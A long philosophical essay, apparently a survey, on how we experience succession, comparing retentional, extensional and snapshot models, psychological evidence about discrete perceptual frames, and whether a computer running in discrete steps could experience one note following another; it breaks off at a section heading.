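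Co-consciousness is also symmetrical. If do is co-conscious with re, then re is co-conscious with do, so the relation can't explain why do seems to flow into re and not the other way round. Dainton therefore adds that contents have a direction of their own. In his view, a heard note flows, and its flow is as essential to it as its pitch or volume. He finds the same flow in an unchanging tone, which we hear continuing from moment to moment.

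Some philosophers who agree that we perceive change see no need for this addition. We hear *do* before *re*, so the two experiences already have an order. Hoerl thinks that when he hears a whizz and then a bang, his awareness of the bang as following the whizz consists in his experience unfolding in that order. Thomas Sattig says that when he watches a leaf move, he sees one momentary state of the leaf immediately replace another, and that people who claim to find more than this in their experience offer only opaque metaphors of flowing. It's difficult to know how Dainton could persuade these philosophers, because he appeals to introspection and they have also introspected and disagree with him.

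Extended experiences also have consequences for the nature of time. *Presentists* think that only the present exists. If they are right, the hearing of do no longer exists when re sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can then no more be part of a unified experience than a non-existent brick can help to hold up a wall. An extensionalist therefore seems to need the past to be real, while a retentional theorist doesn't. The claim about flow may commit Dainton to more. In *Some cosmological implications of temporal experience*, Dainton argues that reality must be dynamic because experience is dynamic and is part of reality.

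### Stretches before instants

Phillips and Matthew Soteriou defend a version of the extensional model that doesn't start with brief phases and then look for something to join them. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) says that our experience has whatever temporal structure the things we perceive seem to have. He also thinks that some stretches of experience are more fundamental than their parts: "it is significant stretches, not instants, that are explanatorily and metaphysically fundamental." He means stretches of about 300 milliseconds or half a second.

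As with the clock's second hand, a batsman sees a cricket ball as moving at a given instant only because that instant falls within a longer experience of the ball's movement. In Soteriou's terms, to find out what state someone is in at a time, we must first ask what state she is in during an interval that includes that time.

Stern had a similar thought about some experiences, taking an example from the philosopher Hans Cornelius. Cornelius observed that a surface feels rough as we run a hand over it, and that the roughness vanishes as soon as we notice the bumps one by one. Stern concluded that analysis creates the elements of such an experience rather than discovering them. But he thought that in a melody or a word of several syllables, the separate elements are there from the beginning. His distinction suggests that the priority of the whole is easier to believe in when a singer slides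 from do up to re than when she sings two detached notes.

Phillips uses the idea that stretches of experience are more basic than the moments within them to explain illusions such as the cutaneous rabbit, in which later taps affect where people report feeling an earlier one. If the basic units of experience last several hundred milliseconds, we have no reason to expect what someone feels at the second tap to be independent of the taps just after it.

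### Turning the argument on extended experiences

Critics of extensionalism reply that its extended experiences are open to much the same complaint as a series of durationless ones.

Extensionalists agree with James that an experience of succession is more than a succession of its temporal parts. If so, some feature should distinguish the two. In *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts*, Chuard argues that extensionalists give no credible reason to believe there is such a feature.

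We can see the difficulty by comparing a listener who hears re following do with one who hears do and then re but not the succession. Both hear do and then re, and we can suppose that each hearing lasts as long in one listener as in the other, with the same gap between them. The listeners would really differ if the first one's hearing of re also presented do as just past, but then we would have adopted the retentional model. We could instead say that the first listener has one experience and the second has two. But as Hoerl remarks about the usual diagrams of the extensional and cinematic models, it is hard to say exactly what the disagreement about "one experience" is.

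Some extensionalists appeal to *direct realism*, the view that we perceive things and events themselves, without any representation in between. They might say that the first listener perceives one event, the change from do to re, while the second perceives two. Hoerl, who favours combining extensionalism with direct realism, thinks this removes any need for a relation that unifies experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees. It considers an act of awareness that lasts through a traffic light's change from red to green, with an earlier phase of awareness of red and a later phase of awareness of green. Unless the person experiences these phases together, she still has two experiences, and the problem about the lights arises again for her awareness of them.

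That leaves the extensionalist with Dainton's co-consciousness or Phillips's priority of the whole. Either would be a real difference between the two listeners. Chuard doubts we have good reason to believe in either, because he thinks a series of snapshots would seem the same to the person who had it.

His complaint assumes that experiences have temporal parts, and Chuard (2023), in *Experiential parts*, asks how we can establish that they do. His earlier work on holism defines temporal parts in a way that both sides could use. If we divide the interval an experience lasts into shorter ones, whatever portion of the experience fills one of these is a temporal part of it. The definition doesn't settle whether the division stops before we reach parts with no duration.

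Suppose that at each instant of the half-second the listener has a durationless experience. The extended experience would then be a series of the sort that extensionalists say is not enough for an experience of succession. They might add that these durationless experiences are co-conscious. But then an experience of succession would consist of durationless experiences joined by co-consciousness, and the conclusion of the extensionalists' argument would be false. This challenge to extensionalism is associated with Michael Pelczar.

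Pelczar (2010), in *Must an Appearance of Succession Involve a Succession of Appearances?*, adds a difficulty about what the parts are like. Dainton thinks that flow is common to all sensation. If he is right, any experiences that make up an experience of something flowing must themselves be experiences of something flowing. Pelczar thinks this makes the account circular, like defining a line segment as a sequence of shorter line segments. So if the parts are static, the extensionalist faces the objection to snapshots, and if they flow, she hasn't explained the flow.

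Pelczar also argues that an experience of succession need not involve any succession of experiences. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every experience presents one state of affairs as preceded by another.
2. One of my experiences was the first.
3. So my first experience presented a succession.
4. When I had it, no succession of experiences had yet occurred in me.
5. So an experience can present a succession without involving a succession of experiences.

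We may doubt the first step because we have no idea what an infant's first experience is like. Pelczar replies that we can imagine a being who comes into existence as an adult and whose first experience is of a tone sliding downwards, as on a trombone. This experience presents change throughout.

The conclusion is compatible with the first experience having taken time. Pelczar grants that it may have consisted of a series of states that weren't experiences, as a game of chess consists of moves that aren't games of chess. But he denies that an experience of succession must have briefer *experiences* as successive parts, a claim that extensionalists use to distinguish their view from Lee's.

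An extensionalist will object to the fourth step. If the first experience lasted half a second, it had a first half, and that was an experience too. Pelczar replies that the first half was then really the first experience. But the same objection applies to that half, and so on. If this never ends, every opening stretch of the being's experience contains a shorter one, so the being had no first experience, even though it came into existence only half a second ago. Pelczar allows that some possible being might be like this. But he says that it couldn't happen to a being whose experiences must each last for some minimum time, and that as far as we know we are such beings.

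### Dainton's parts that always take time

Dainton answers that a stream of consciousness never divides into instants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes our streams as "essentially extended continua" whose smallest parts still have some duration. If he is right, the extensionalist can reject durationless experiences without rejecting the extended ones her own theory relies on. On this view, co-consciousness doesn't connect durationless experiences because there are none, since every sensation flows and flowing takes time.

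Dainton suggested that the flow in all sensation may be why we can't conceive of a durationless sensory experience existing on its own. Pelczar suspects a mistake here. Even if every experience presents things as going on over time (its content), it doesn't follow that every experience itself (the vehicle) goes on over time.

Dainton can close the gap with his simple conception. If a heard note is itself the experience, rather than the object of some further act of awareness, then a note that takes time to flow is an experience that takes time. The reply works, but it won't persuade anyone who distinguishes an experience's content from its vehicle. Grush and Tye would say that the note's flow belongs to what the experience represents, and the argument would face the same objection to premise (2) as before.

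The smallest parts raise a further problem. Suppose each lasts a hundredth of a second. Such a part contains no briefer experiences. If it flows, something seems to the listener to be going on even though no succession of experiences occurs within it. This is very close to what Pelczar wanted to establish, and it makes the smallest parts look like miniature versions of Lee's atomic experiences. If the smallest parts don't flow, Dainton must give up his claim that all sensation does, and explain how a flowing note can consist of parts that don't.

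Dainton would probably say that these brief contents flow. He could add that flow is less than succession, since hearing a note continue for a hundredth of a second isn't yet hearing one note follow another. Pelczar would disagree, because he thinks that for something to seem to continue is for it to seem to be the case at one time and then at a later time. But the charge of circularity is much weaker here. A line segment does consist of shorter segments, even though saying so is a poor definition of a segment. Dainton takes flow as basic rather than trying to define it, and uses co-consciousness to explain how flowing contents combine into an experience of *do* followed by *re*.

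The drawback is that much of what we wanted to understand about the experience of time is now treated as basic. If the smallest parts of experience last a hundredth of a second, fifty of them fill the specious present. On Dainton's account, these very brief experiences can together amount to an experience of succession, provided that each of them flows and is co-conscious with the others, so the problem with snapshots is not their brevity.

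### The Phillips–Soteriou reply

Phillips and Soteriou can allow that the listener is experiencing something at every instant of the half-second, but they will deny that her experience is built from these instants. A bridge has a midpoint but isn't built from midpoints, and its midpoint is where it is only because of where the whole bridge is. If what she experiences at an instant depends on the longer stretch in the same way, the stretch can't be built from the instants.

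This also gives Chuard the difference he asked for. When a listener hears re following do, her hearing of re gets part of its character from the longer experience it belongs to. This isn't so for someone who hears both notes but not their succession.

Chuard argues that this kind of dependence, when it runs from a whole to its parts over time, is either inconsistent or at odds with widespread assumptions about the mechanisms that produce experience. Suppose two listeners, each hearing a different singer, are exactly alike until the singers reach the end of do. One singer then slides up to re, and the other stops. If the first listener experiences the last few milliseconds of do as already giving way to re, because those milliseconds belong to a longer experience of the change, and the second listener doesn't, their experiences differ while their brains and everything that has happened to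 them so far are the same. So either the later note affects the earlier experience, or what someone experiences at a time doesn't depend only on what has happened in her brain up to then.

Phillips can accept the second possibility without supposing that causes work backwards. Whether a goal is the winning goal depends on whether anyone scores afterwards, but later play doesn't alter the kick or what it was like for the player at the time. If the hearing of *do* depends on what follows only in this way, Chuard has no reason to deny it. But if the whole experience is to explain how things look or sound at an instant, Phillips needs the stronger claim that what it was like to hear the end of *do* depended on something that hadn't happened yet. Many people will find that too much to accept.

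He could instead weaken the priority claim. Chuard points out that a whole and its parts can depend on each other in different respects. What a hand does may depend on what the whole arm does, while the weight of the arm depends partly on the weight of the hand. In the same way, the batsman's experience at an instant might depend on the longer experience for how it presents the ball's movement, while the longer experience might depend on its parts for how it presents the ball's colour. This is easier to believe, but the parts would then have some character of their own, and we would still need to ask why a series of them, in the right relations, isn't enough.

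One argument for the stronger view is that an experience with a different felt character would be a different experience. So if the hearing of re gets some of its character from the whole, that very hearing couldn't have existed without the whole. Chuard replies that the reasoning works equally well in reverse. The character of the hearing of re is part of the character of the whole, so that very whole couldn't have existed without the hearing of re. Each would depend on the other, and neither would be more fundamental.

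Phillips also needs to say which stretches of experience are basic. A whole day's experience presumably isn't, so there must be some upper limit. Stretches below that limit overlap, so the hearing of re belongs to both [do-re] and [re-mi]. If it takes some of its character from [re-mi], then part of [do-re] depends for its character on mi. This may be harmless if re gets nothing from [re-mi] except that it gives way to mi, but it is less so if [do-re] is supposed to be basic and complete in itself.

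### Rashbrook on processes and states

Soteriou distinguishes mental processes from mental states, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rashbrook uses the distinction to answer Pelczar. A process, such as running a race, unfolds over time. It has a first half and a second half, and no moment contains the whole of it. A state, such as knowing the way home, doesn't unfold, since someone who knows the way for an hour knows all of it throughout that hour.

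A runner may be in the state of running at exactly noon without there being a durationless run at noon. She is in that state because a run is going on, and the run's parts are shorter runs that all take time. Similarly, if hearing is a process, the listener may be in the state of hearing do give way to re at any instant of the half-second without having a durationless experience. The challenge about instants seems to depend on inferring, from the fact that she is in a conscious state at every instant, that she has an experience at every instant and that the half-second consists of these experiences.

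Pelczar himself makes a similar distinction, between existing *at* a moment and existing *for* a moment. He observes that the Battle of Gettysburg lasted many milliseconds without consisting of many one-millisecond battles, and argues from this that one lasting experience needn't involve many experiences. An extensionalist can use the same example to argue that a lasting experience needn't involve durationless ones.

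The same distinction makes the principle of simultaneous awareness look more plausible than it is. Extensionalists can agree that there are moments at which the listener is hearing *do* give way to *re*, but they deny that her hearing is complete at any of those moments.

This reply assumes less than the claim that wholes come before their parts. Soteriou accepts both, but one could hold that hearing is a process whose earlier and later phases completely determine what the whole is like. One would then not need to say that what someone hears now depends on what she will hear next.

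But the distinction leaves open whether the phases are themselves experiences. If the first tenth of a second of hearing is an experience, Pelczar can ask whether it presented a succession, and if so, what succession of experiences it involved. If it isn't an experience, hearing is like his game of chess, a process whose parts are of a different kind from the whole. The listener's experience would still take up time, but it would have no briefer experiences as parts. Lee describes his atomic experiences in the same way, and the only remaining disagreement with him would be about how long such an experience lasts.

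The distinction doesn't help with Chuard's two listeners either. A relay race and a run of the same length by one person both consist of shorter runs, one after another. We can know that every part of a run takes time without knowing what makes successive parts belong to a single run. We can explain the single run by saying that the same person keeps going, but this doesn't distinguish the two listeners, because each of them hears do and then hears re, and only one hears the succession.

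## What must be added before the argument reaches physical states

No premise in the case against durationless experiences is about brains or computers. Even if the case succeeds, using it against a computer requires a further premise at step 3.

1. Experiences of succession are not assembled from durationless experiences.
2. If a computer had experiences, their physical basis would be a discrete sequence of computational states.
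3. (A linking premise.)
4. So no computer has an experience of succession.

Without step 3 the conclusion doesn't follow, because step 1 is about what experiences consist of and step 2 is about what they depend on. A chess game consists of moves, and a game played online depends on electrical signals, but the signals aren't moves. Also, "discrete" doesn't mean "durationless", since a computational state lasts at least one tick of the computer's clock.

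Three claims might fill the gap:

- The *fixing premise*: the physical state at a time fixes what someone experiences at that time.
- The *separateness premise*: each physical state produces its own separate experience.
- The *continuity premise*: a continuous experience needs a continuous physical basis.

These are reconstructions, not quotations. The philosophers and psychologists discussed below write about human experience, and the conclusions about computers are inferences from their views.

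### Does the state at a time fix the experience at that time?

Given the fixing premise, a computer's state at any moment determines what it experiences at that moment, regardless of what came before or comes after. Its stream of consciousness could then contain only what each state provides on its own, and extensionalists think such a series isn't enough for an experience of succession.

But extensionalists who treat stretches of experience as more basic than instants reject the fixing premise. Phillips shows why with the cutaneous rabbit, an illusion in which taps at the wrist seem to run up the arm when later taps land nearer the elbow. He compares it with a trial that ends after the five taps at the wrist. If the taps are 60 milliseconds apart, the second comes 240 milliseconds before the first tap away from the wrist. Until then, the same things happen to the person on both trials, so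 we can suppose her brain is in the same state on both 100 milliseconds after the second tap. On the fixing premise, what she feels at that moment must also be the same. Phillips thinks we can't assume this, because the moment belongs to a different stretch of experience on each trial. So he can't insist that a computer's experience at a moment depends only on its state at that moment.

Dainton explains the rabbit by saying that the brain processes all the taps before it produces any experience of them, which is compatible with the fixing premise. But he holds that every experience flows and that flowing takes time, so he would presumably deny that a state at an instant is enough for any experience. He could accept that what happens physically during a short interval fixes what someone experiences during it. That weaker claim does not count against computers having experiences, because a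 computer also passes through a series of states in half a second, and the whole series could fix the experience.

"Fixes" is ambiguous too. If a computer runs a deterministic program with all its input in memory, its present state determines every later state. The present state would then indirectly fix any experience that depended on the whole series of states. For the argument to count against computers, the fixing premise must mean that a state fixes the experience by itself, regardless of which states it leads to.

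Some philosophers can accept the premise even in that sense, but they have no reason to exclude computers in particular. A retentional theorist who believes in momentary experiences thinks one state can be enough for hearing *re* as following *do*. A snapshot theorist thinks nobody has experiences of succession, so lacking them would not distinguish a computer from us.

### One experience for each state?

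Suppose a computer's clock ticks a billion times a second. On the separateness premise, the computer would have up to 500 million separate experiences in half a second, one for each state. If each state merely produced *an* experience, an extensionalist could still ask whether co-consciousness joins those experiences, as it joins the hearing of do with the hearing of re. Calling the experiences separate rules this out without giving a reason.

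An alternative is that many states are jointly the basis of a single experience, and that no state has an experience of its own. Temperature works like this. In a gas, the average energy with which molecules move from place to place is

3kT/2

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The temperature depends on all the molecules, but a single molecule has only a speed, and we can't find the temperature of the gas by collecting the temperatures of its molecules. Similarly, 500 million states might together be the basis of one half-second experience.

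In *Experience and Time*, Phillips rejects the idea that experience is "homoeomerous" down to instants and that we could therefore analyse it into independent short slices. The separateness premise makes a similar assumption, that each slice of the basis of experience must have a corresponding slice of experience.

Some neuroscientists also think that the basis of an experience can be spread over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent and Wittmann complain that most leading theories of consciousness deal only with neural processes shorter than 300 milliseconds. They name two exceptions, recurrent processing theory and Northoff's temporospatial theory, which connect experienced succession with oscillations that last significantly longer.

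The comparison with temperature has several weaknesses. The molecules in a gas all exist at once, whereas most of the computer's states are over by the time the last one occurs. Tempo would be a closer comparison, since a drummer's 120 beats a minute also depend on events at different times. Temperature also doesn't depend on order. If two molecules of the same kind exchanged velocities, the gas would be just as warm, but a listener who heard the same notes in the opposite order would have a different experience. So the basis of an experience of succession must include how the states are arranged and perhaps how each one causes the next.

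A more serious weakness of the comparison is that physicists can explain why fast-moving molecules make a gas expand or melt ice, but nobody can explain in the same way why a series of computational states adds up to hearing a melody. The comparison therefore shows that we need not accept the separateness premise, but not that a series of states is ever the joint basis of an experience.

Even if the separateness premise were true, the argument would still need the claim that no single state can be enough for an experience of succession. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) deny this in *Time Slices*. They propose that the brain first analyses visual input unconsciously and almost continuously, with high temporal resolution. Features such as colour become conscious together when this processing is complete. On their account, the brain records duration as a quantity, much as it records other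 features. If they are right, one conscious episode can present a whole movement, so people could experience change even if each state had its own separate episode.

### Does a flowing experience need a flowing basis?

The continuity premise comes closest to what many people find troubling about the idea of a conscious computer, which is that experience seems to flow while a computation proceeds in steps.

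Bergson called lived consciousness *durée*, or duration, and thought we can't explain its continual flow in terms of anything simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a shooting star, which we see as "a line of fire". He described our sensation of its motion as "absolutely indivisible". On his view, dividing the star's path into any number of segments doesn't divide the sensation.

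If the sensation has no parts, it can't consist of steps, but it could still *depend* on them, because something indivisible can depend on something with many parts. For example, a body's centre of mass is a single point, yet its position depends on where every part of the body is. Bergson's claim therefore requires an additional premise to yield the continuity premise.

Dainton's view is more useful here, because he thinks that a stream of consciousness has parts and that all of them flow. We can combine it with the principle that physical processes determine consciousness, which philosophers call *supervenience*. Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues rely on this principle in *In the interest of saving time*, a critique of theories on which perception comes in discrete steps. They object that if perception changed while the brain stayed the same, the principle would be false. The combined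 argument would go as follows.

1. When someone hears a note flow, her experience changes during every interval, however short.
2. Her experience can't change unless its physical basis changes.
3. A computational state doesn't change between one step and the next.
4. So a sequence of computational states can't be the physical basis of her experience.

This argument is valid, and it explains why discreteness might matter even when the steps are tiny. If the computation ticked a billion times a second, her experience would still flow during each billionth of a second in which the computation did not change.

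Introspection can't support step 1 at this scale. The shortest gap people can detect between two sounds is about 2 milliseconds, two million times as long as the tick. An experience that changed a billion times a second would presumably seem as smooth to us as one that changed continuously. Even Phillips, who thinks our experience has whatever temporal structure its objects seem to have, doesn't think it takes on structure too fine for us to perceive. We can therefore accept that experience never *seems* to stop and start without accepting that it is infinitely divisible.

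Step 2 faces a different objection. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), replying to Fekete and colleagues in *Building perception block by block*, agree that different percepts require different brain states but deny that a perceived change must correspond to a change in the brain. When we see a ball travel from A to B, a single brain state could encode the whole movement, just as one number could encode how long a flash lasted.

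With this reply, Doerig and colleagues conclude that our experience of motion only seems to extend in time. Extensionalists can't accept that conclusion, but they can defend supervenience differently, by saying that two people's experiences over half a second can't differ unless something physical also differs over that half-second. This still makes experience depend on the physical world, without requiring every tiny part of an experience to have its own physical change. Fekete and colleagues themselves require that if one experience comes before another, the neural events responsible for them come in the same order. A discrete sequence can satisfy that requirement because its members are ordered.

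James's slogan doesn't support the continuity premise either. It means that a series of feelings needn't be enough for a feeling of succession, which leaves open whether the physical basis of a feeling must be continuous. Phillips points out that people often quote the slogan but rarely mention James's immediate reaction to the view he was criticising. James imagined someone who reasons that outer events leave a matching succession in the brain, that the stream of thought copies the brain's changes, and that the mind thereby comes to know how events are ordered in time. He found the idea natural but "unfortunately too crude". So he was denying that succession in the brain is *sufficient* for awareness of succession. The continuity premise concerns what is *necessary*, so one could accept or reject it while agreeing with everything James says here.

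Something discontinuous can also look continuous. *An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* cites the tunnel effect, in which an object disappears behind a screen and reappears on the other side, and people have the impression of one uninterrupted movement. Such cases show that a continuous experience doesn't need a continuous stimulus, but they don't refute the continuity premise, because the brain processes that produce the impression might be continuous.

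### Applying the same reasoning to a brain

Without these premises, the objection that a computer is only ever in one momentary state after another also applies to a brain as classical physics describes it.

In classical mechanics, a particle's state at an instant consists of its position x and its momentum p. If its mass is m, its position changes at the rate

dx/dt = p/m

and its momentum changes at a rate equal to the force on it. The state of a whole brain includes the positions and momenta of all its particles, together with the electric and magnetic fields around them. Throughout the half-second in which a listener hears do give way to re, her brain is in exactly one such state at each instant. Someone who argues from momentary states alone therefore has to accept the following argument as well.

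1. Nothing that is only ever in one momentary state after another can be the physical basis of an experience of succession.
2. A brain is only ever in one momentary state after another.
3. So a brain can't be the physical basis of an experience of succession.

An extensionalist who thinks that our experiences depend on our brains can't accept this conclusion, because her theory starts from the claim that we experience succession. She must reject step 1, so she can't use it against computers. We can call this the *parity objection*.

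One might reply that a brain's states follow one another without gaps, while a computer's states come in steps. That is an objection to discreteness rather than to momentary states, so it depends on the continuity premise again. Extensionalists have reason to be wary of this reply. They deny that packing static experiences more densely would turn them into an experience of succession, so it would be odd if packing physical states more densely made the difference.

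Another reply is that a brain's state includes momentum, so it isn't static like a photograph. But any account of velocity at an instant that is true of the ions in a neuron is also true of the electrons in a chip. The suggestion that physical processes are more basic than the instants within them also applies to both, since both have electrical processes.

The parity objection shows only that a critic has to identify a difference between brains and computers that matters to consciousness, other than being in one state at a time. Such a difference may exist, and the objection doesn't show that any computer is conscious.

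### Zhou's argument that nothing physical is enough

One can accept the conclusion about brains. Lyu Zhou argues in *Consciousness breaks from the physical world by keeping the past alive* that consciousness isn't physical because it has a structure that nothing physical could have. Zhou calls this structure *holistic* and distinguishes the problem it poses from the more familiar one of why brain activity should give rise to sensations such as the smell of a rotten potato.

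1. We experience change, and change consists in there being different states at different times.
2. So an experience of change must have a temporal span, like a short film.
3. Durationless snapshots couldn't add up to such a span, because any number of zeros add up to zero.
4. So an experience of change is an extended whole that we can't break down into ever smaller experiences.
5. Physical change isn't like this, because each physical state replaces the one before it, and the past is then gone.
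6. So consciousness isn't physical.

Zhou's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists two journal articles on related themes, one with "mereological inversion" in its title. The phrase suggests reversing the usual view that wholes depend on their parts. Wang uses the same phrase in setting out another argument against physicalism in *An Anti-Physicalist Argument from the Unity of Consciousness*.

The early steps face objections we have already discussed. A retentional theorist will deny that step 2 follows from step 1, since an experience might present an interval without lasting for one. Step 3 relies on a rule for addition that doesn't apply to all the instants in an interval, as Grünbaum explained. And even if experiences have no durationless parts, they may have brief ones, as Dainton believes.

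Step 5 is harder to assess because it depends on what "gone" means. If past physical states no longer exist, it's unclear how the earlier part of an experience can still exist. Zhou seems to answer that consciousness actively retains the past within the present. That sounds more like the retentional model than the extensional one, and a brain can also retain something of the past as a trace. If past states do exist, as many philosophers think, a physical process can be a whole that extends through time, just as an experience can.

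To get from step 4 to step 6, Zhou also needs the premise that if an experience of change doesn't consist of briefer experiences, its physical basis can't consist of briefer physical states. The first claim doesn't entail the second. The temperature of a gas, for example, doesn't consist of smaller temperatures, but it depends entirely on the molecules.

Zhou could respond that temperature isn't a real case of holism, because the facts about the molecules determine every fact about the temperature. On this view, the physical states would not determine whether someone was having a unified experience of change. This response is reasonable, but it moves the argument closer to the familiar problem of explaining consciousness in physical terms, which Zhou hoped to avoid.

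If Zhou is right, neither a computer's physical states nor a brain's are enough for an experience of succession. We evidently have such experiences, so something non-physical must accompany our brains. We would need a further reason to think that it couldn't also accompany a computer.

### Do we perceive in frames?

Bergson and Dainton both think that human experience is continuous. Some psychologists think that conscious perception comes in discrete *frames*, each of which lasts for a fraction of a second and stays the same until another replaces it. Peter White reviewed the evidence in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White 2018). The proposals he discusses give different estimates of how long a frame lasts, including 50, 80 and 100 milliseconds.

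One source of evidence is an illusion in which a spinning wheel seems to turn backwards. This can happen in films because the camera samples the wheel's position at intervals, but people sometimes see a similar reversal when they watch a real patterned disc under steady light. In one study, they saw it most often when the disc's dark and light spokes alternated about ten times a second, which suggested that vision also takes samples.

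White isn't persuaded. Even at that rate, people reported the reversal on no more than 30 per cent of trials. They first had to watch the disc for at least 14 seconds, and when they watched two patterns at once, sometimes only one of them reversed. If vision always divided everything into frames, the illusion should be more reliable.

People are also more likely to detect a faint stimulus at some points in certain brain rhythms than at others, most clearly in rhythms of about 7 and 10 cycles a second. But the phase of the rhythm explains only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in what people perceive, so attention seems to rise and fall rather than switch on and off. White adds that a rhythm in the processes leading to a conscious percept needn't be a rhythm in the percept itself.

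Other results count more directly against frames. Efron and Lee lit a line on a rotating disc with brief flashes. Because each line stays visible for a moment after its flash, people see several at once. If each stays visible for 100 milliseconds and the flashes are 50 milliseconds apart, they should see two. The number of lines people saw changed gradually as the interval between flashes changed, whereas it should have changed in jumps if people saw whatever fell within a frame of fixed length.

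People can also tell that two events less than 6 milliseconds apart aren't simultaneous. If everything within a frame seems simultaneous, as many theorists have assumed, frames must be shorter than that. White suggests that frame theorists instead define a frame as the time between updates, so that it could contain the information that one event followed another.

Combining the senses raises a further problem. White imagines frames of 100 milliseconds in vision and 70 in hearing. If a visual and an auditory frame began together, the next pair to do so would start 700 milliseconds later, so it's unclear how the brain would match most sounds with sights.

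White thinks it very unlikely that frames cover all of conscious perception, or even all of one sense, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the frame hypothesis. Frames confined to particular perceptual processes would be harder to rule out, but he isn't optimistic about them either.

After White's review, Fekete and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of an awake monkey to predict how it would respond to signals that switched at different rates. The predicted response followed abrupt switches at 2 cycles a second but became smooth at 20. They concluded that this part of the brain can't switch between discrete states fast enough to explain what we see. They acknowledge that their prediction assumes responses add up in a simple way, which may not be true.

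Doerig and colleagues answer that one brain state can encode a whole movement, so the brain doesn't need to switch states so quickly. They also argue for discrete perception. When two discs flash one after the other in different places, we often see a single moving disc. If perception drew on a window that slid continuously over recent events, they say, we should see the first disc standing still, then a movement, then the second disc standing still.

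This argument assumes that each position of the window produces its own experience, which is close to the separateness premise. Phillips would deny this assumption because he thinks that what someone sees when the first disc flashes depends on the longer stretch of experience containing that moment.

White returned to the subject in a letter to *Inference* (2022), discussing experiments in which people saw two patterns in quick succession, each for 30 milliseconds, and perceived a single blend of the two. A magnetic pulse to the brain could alter the blend as late as 370 milliseconds after the first pattern appeared. Herzog and colleagues had proposed frames of about 400 milliseconds, partly on this evidence. White replied that the brain combines other kinds of information over 80, 240 or 500 milliseconds, so no single frame length fits them all. He thinks it more likely that the results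 of different processes reach consciousness separately, each when it is ready.

Others are more sympathetic to frames. In a review in *Inference*, Rufin VanRullen found discrete updating compelling but thought two percepts a second was probably too slow, and another letter to *Inference* argued that consciousness occurs only at certain moments. *Conscious active inference II* also defends discrete moments of experience, within a speculative quantum theory of consciousness. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* draws a weaker conclusion from the evidence, that our access to what we perceive fluctuates rhythmically.

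If perception came in frames, the consequences would depend on what a frame contained. Herzog and colleagues favour an account in which one unchanging episode can present a movement from beginning to end. On that account, extensionalism would be wrong about us, and it could hardly be a reason to deny that computers experience succession.

If each frame instead lasted 50 milliseconds and presented no succession, ten would fit into a specious present of half a second. An extensionalist could then say that co-consciousness joined them into one experience, although Dainton would have to give up his view that all experience flows. The continuity premise might still be true, since continuous brain processes could produce the frames. But it would no longer count against computers, because a computer wouldn't need continuous experience to have experience like ours.

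If White is right that there are no such frames, that doesn't establish the continuity premise either. Human perception and the brain processes behind it could both be continuous even if continuous perception doesn't require continuous brain processes. To find out whether it does, we would need to know whether the same experience could have had a discrete basis, and we can't learn that from experiments on human brains alone.

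## What the argument implies for minds run in computational steps

If a computation can be conscious, could it experience one note as following another? Suppose a computer simulates a listener's brain and updates the whole simulation once every millisecond. A simulated singer holds *do* for 300 milliseconds and then *re* for 300. If we ignore the delay between a sound and hearing it, states 1 to 300 cover *do* and states 301 to 600 cover *re*.

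Snapshot theorists will deny that the simulated listener experiences succession, just as they deny that we do. If the simulation reproduces the fresh memories and smooth transitions that Chuard appeals to, it should seem to her that *re* follows *do*, as it seems to us.

Retentional theorists will look for one state, or a short run of states, that presents *re* as sounding now and *do* as just past. State 350, which comes 50 milliseconds into *re*, would contain simulated versions of whatever traces of *do* a real brain has at that point. If such traces are enough for us to experience succession, they should be enough for her. Integrated information theorists would disagree because they reject our starting assumption. As Campero and colleagues explain, these theorists think consciousness depends on a machine's physical connections, regardless of what it simulates.

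For extensionalists, experiencing succession takes a run of states. On Dainton's estimate, experiences can be co-conscious if they are no more than half a second apart, which here means 500 states. What she hears around state 250 could be co-conscious with what she hears around state 350, but nothing at state 50 could be with anything at state 580. She would hear the end of *do* give way to *re* without having both whole notes in one specious present. The linking premises would change this conclusion.

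| View | Can she hear *re* as following *do*? | Does the verdict distinguish her from us? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | No, though it may seem to her that she does | No |
| Retentional | Yes, if a state or short run of states presents *do* as just past | No |
| Extensional, with no linking premise | Possibly, if a run of states is jointly the basis of one experience | No |
| Extensional, with the fixing premise | No, because each state settles her experience by itself | No, since a brain is also in one state at a time |
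| Extensional, with the separateness premise | No, because she has 600 separate experiences | Only if a brain's states don't each produce a separate experience |
| Extensional, with the continuity premise | No, because nothing in the computation changes within a millisecond | Yes, if brain processes are continuous |

Only the continuity premise relies on an obvious difference between the computer and a brain. But we can't tell by introspection whether our own experience changes within every millisecond.

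### One step an hour

If the computer instead performs one update an hour, the same 600 states take 25 days, and each note lasts twelve and a half days. Each state still leads to the next in the same way, so if the simulation continues and the listener describes what she heard, she will describe two short notes, exactly as she would at full speed.

Extensionalists hold that an experience of succession takes up time, and the slow run takes plenty of time. They still need to know whether the half-second limit on co-consciousness is measured in seconds or in steps. If it is measured in seconds, then because each state lasts an hour, the limit covers at most two neighbouring states, and she never hears *do* give way to *re* as we do. If it is a limit of 500 steps, one experience can last 500 hours, or nearly 21 days. The argument about instants doesn't settle which is right, because it rules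 out only experiences that last no time at all.

The evidence for the half-second figure also doesn't show whether the limit is on elapsed time or on the amount of processing. It comes from people, whose brains do roughly the same amount of processing in every half-second, so any experiment on them would give the same results either way.

Tye's story about the frozen listener supports counting steps. He thinks she would hear *mi* follow *re* as usual even if God froze everything for five years in between. The slow run amounts to 599 shorter pauses, so anyone who accepts Tye's verdict about one long pause needs a reason to reject it here. One possible reason is that God froze the whole universe, whereas the world around the computer carries on. Someone who thinks no time passes when nothing changes anywhere could treat the two cases differently.

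Phillips faces a harder choice, because he thinks our experience has whatever temporal structure its objects seem to have. If that structure includes duration, then when hearing *do* takes twelve and a half days, the note should seem to last twelve and a half days. But the listener will say it was short. Phillips could answer that she is wrong about her own experience, or that she had no such experience. He could also require only the *order* of experiences to match the order of the notes, in which case both runs qualify.

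### A computation paused for a thousand years

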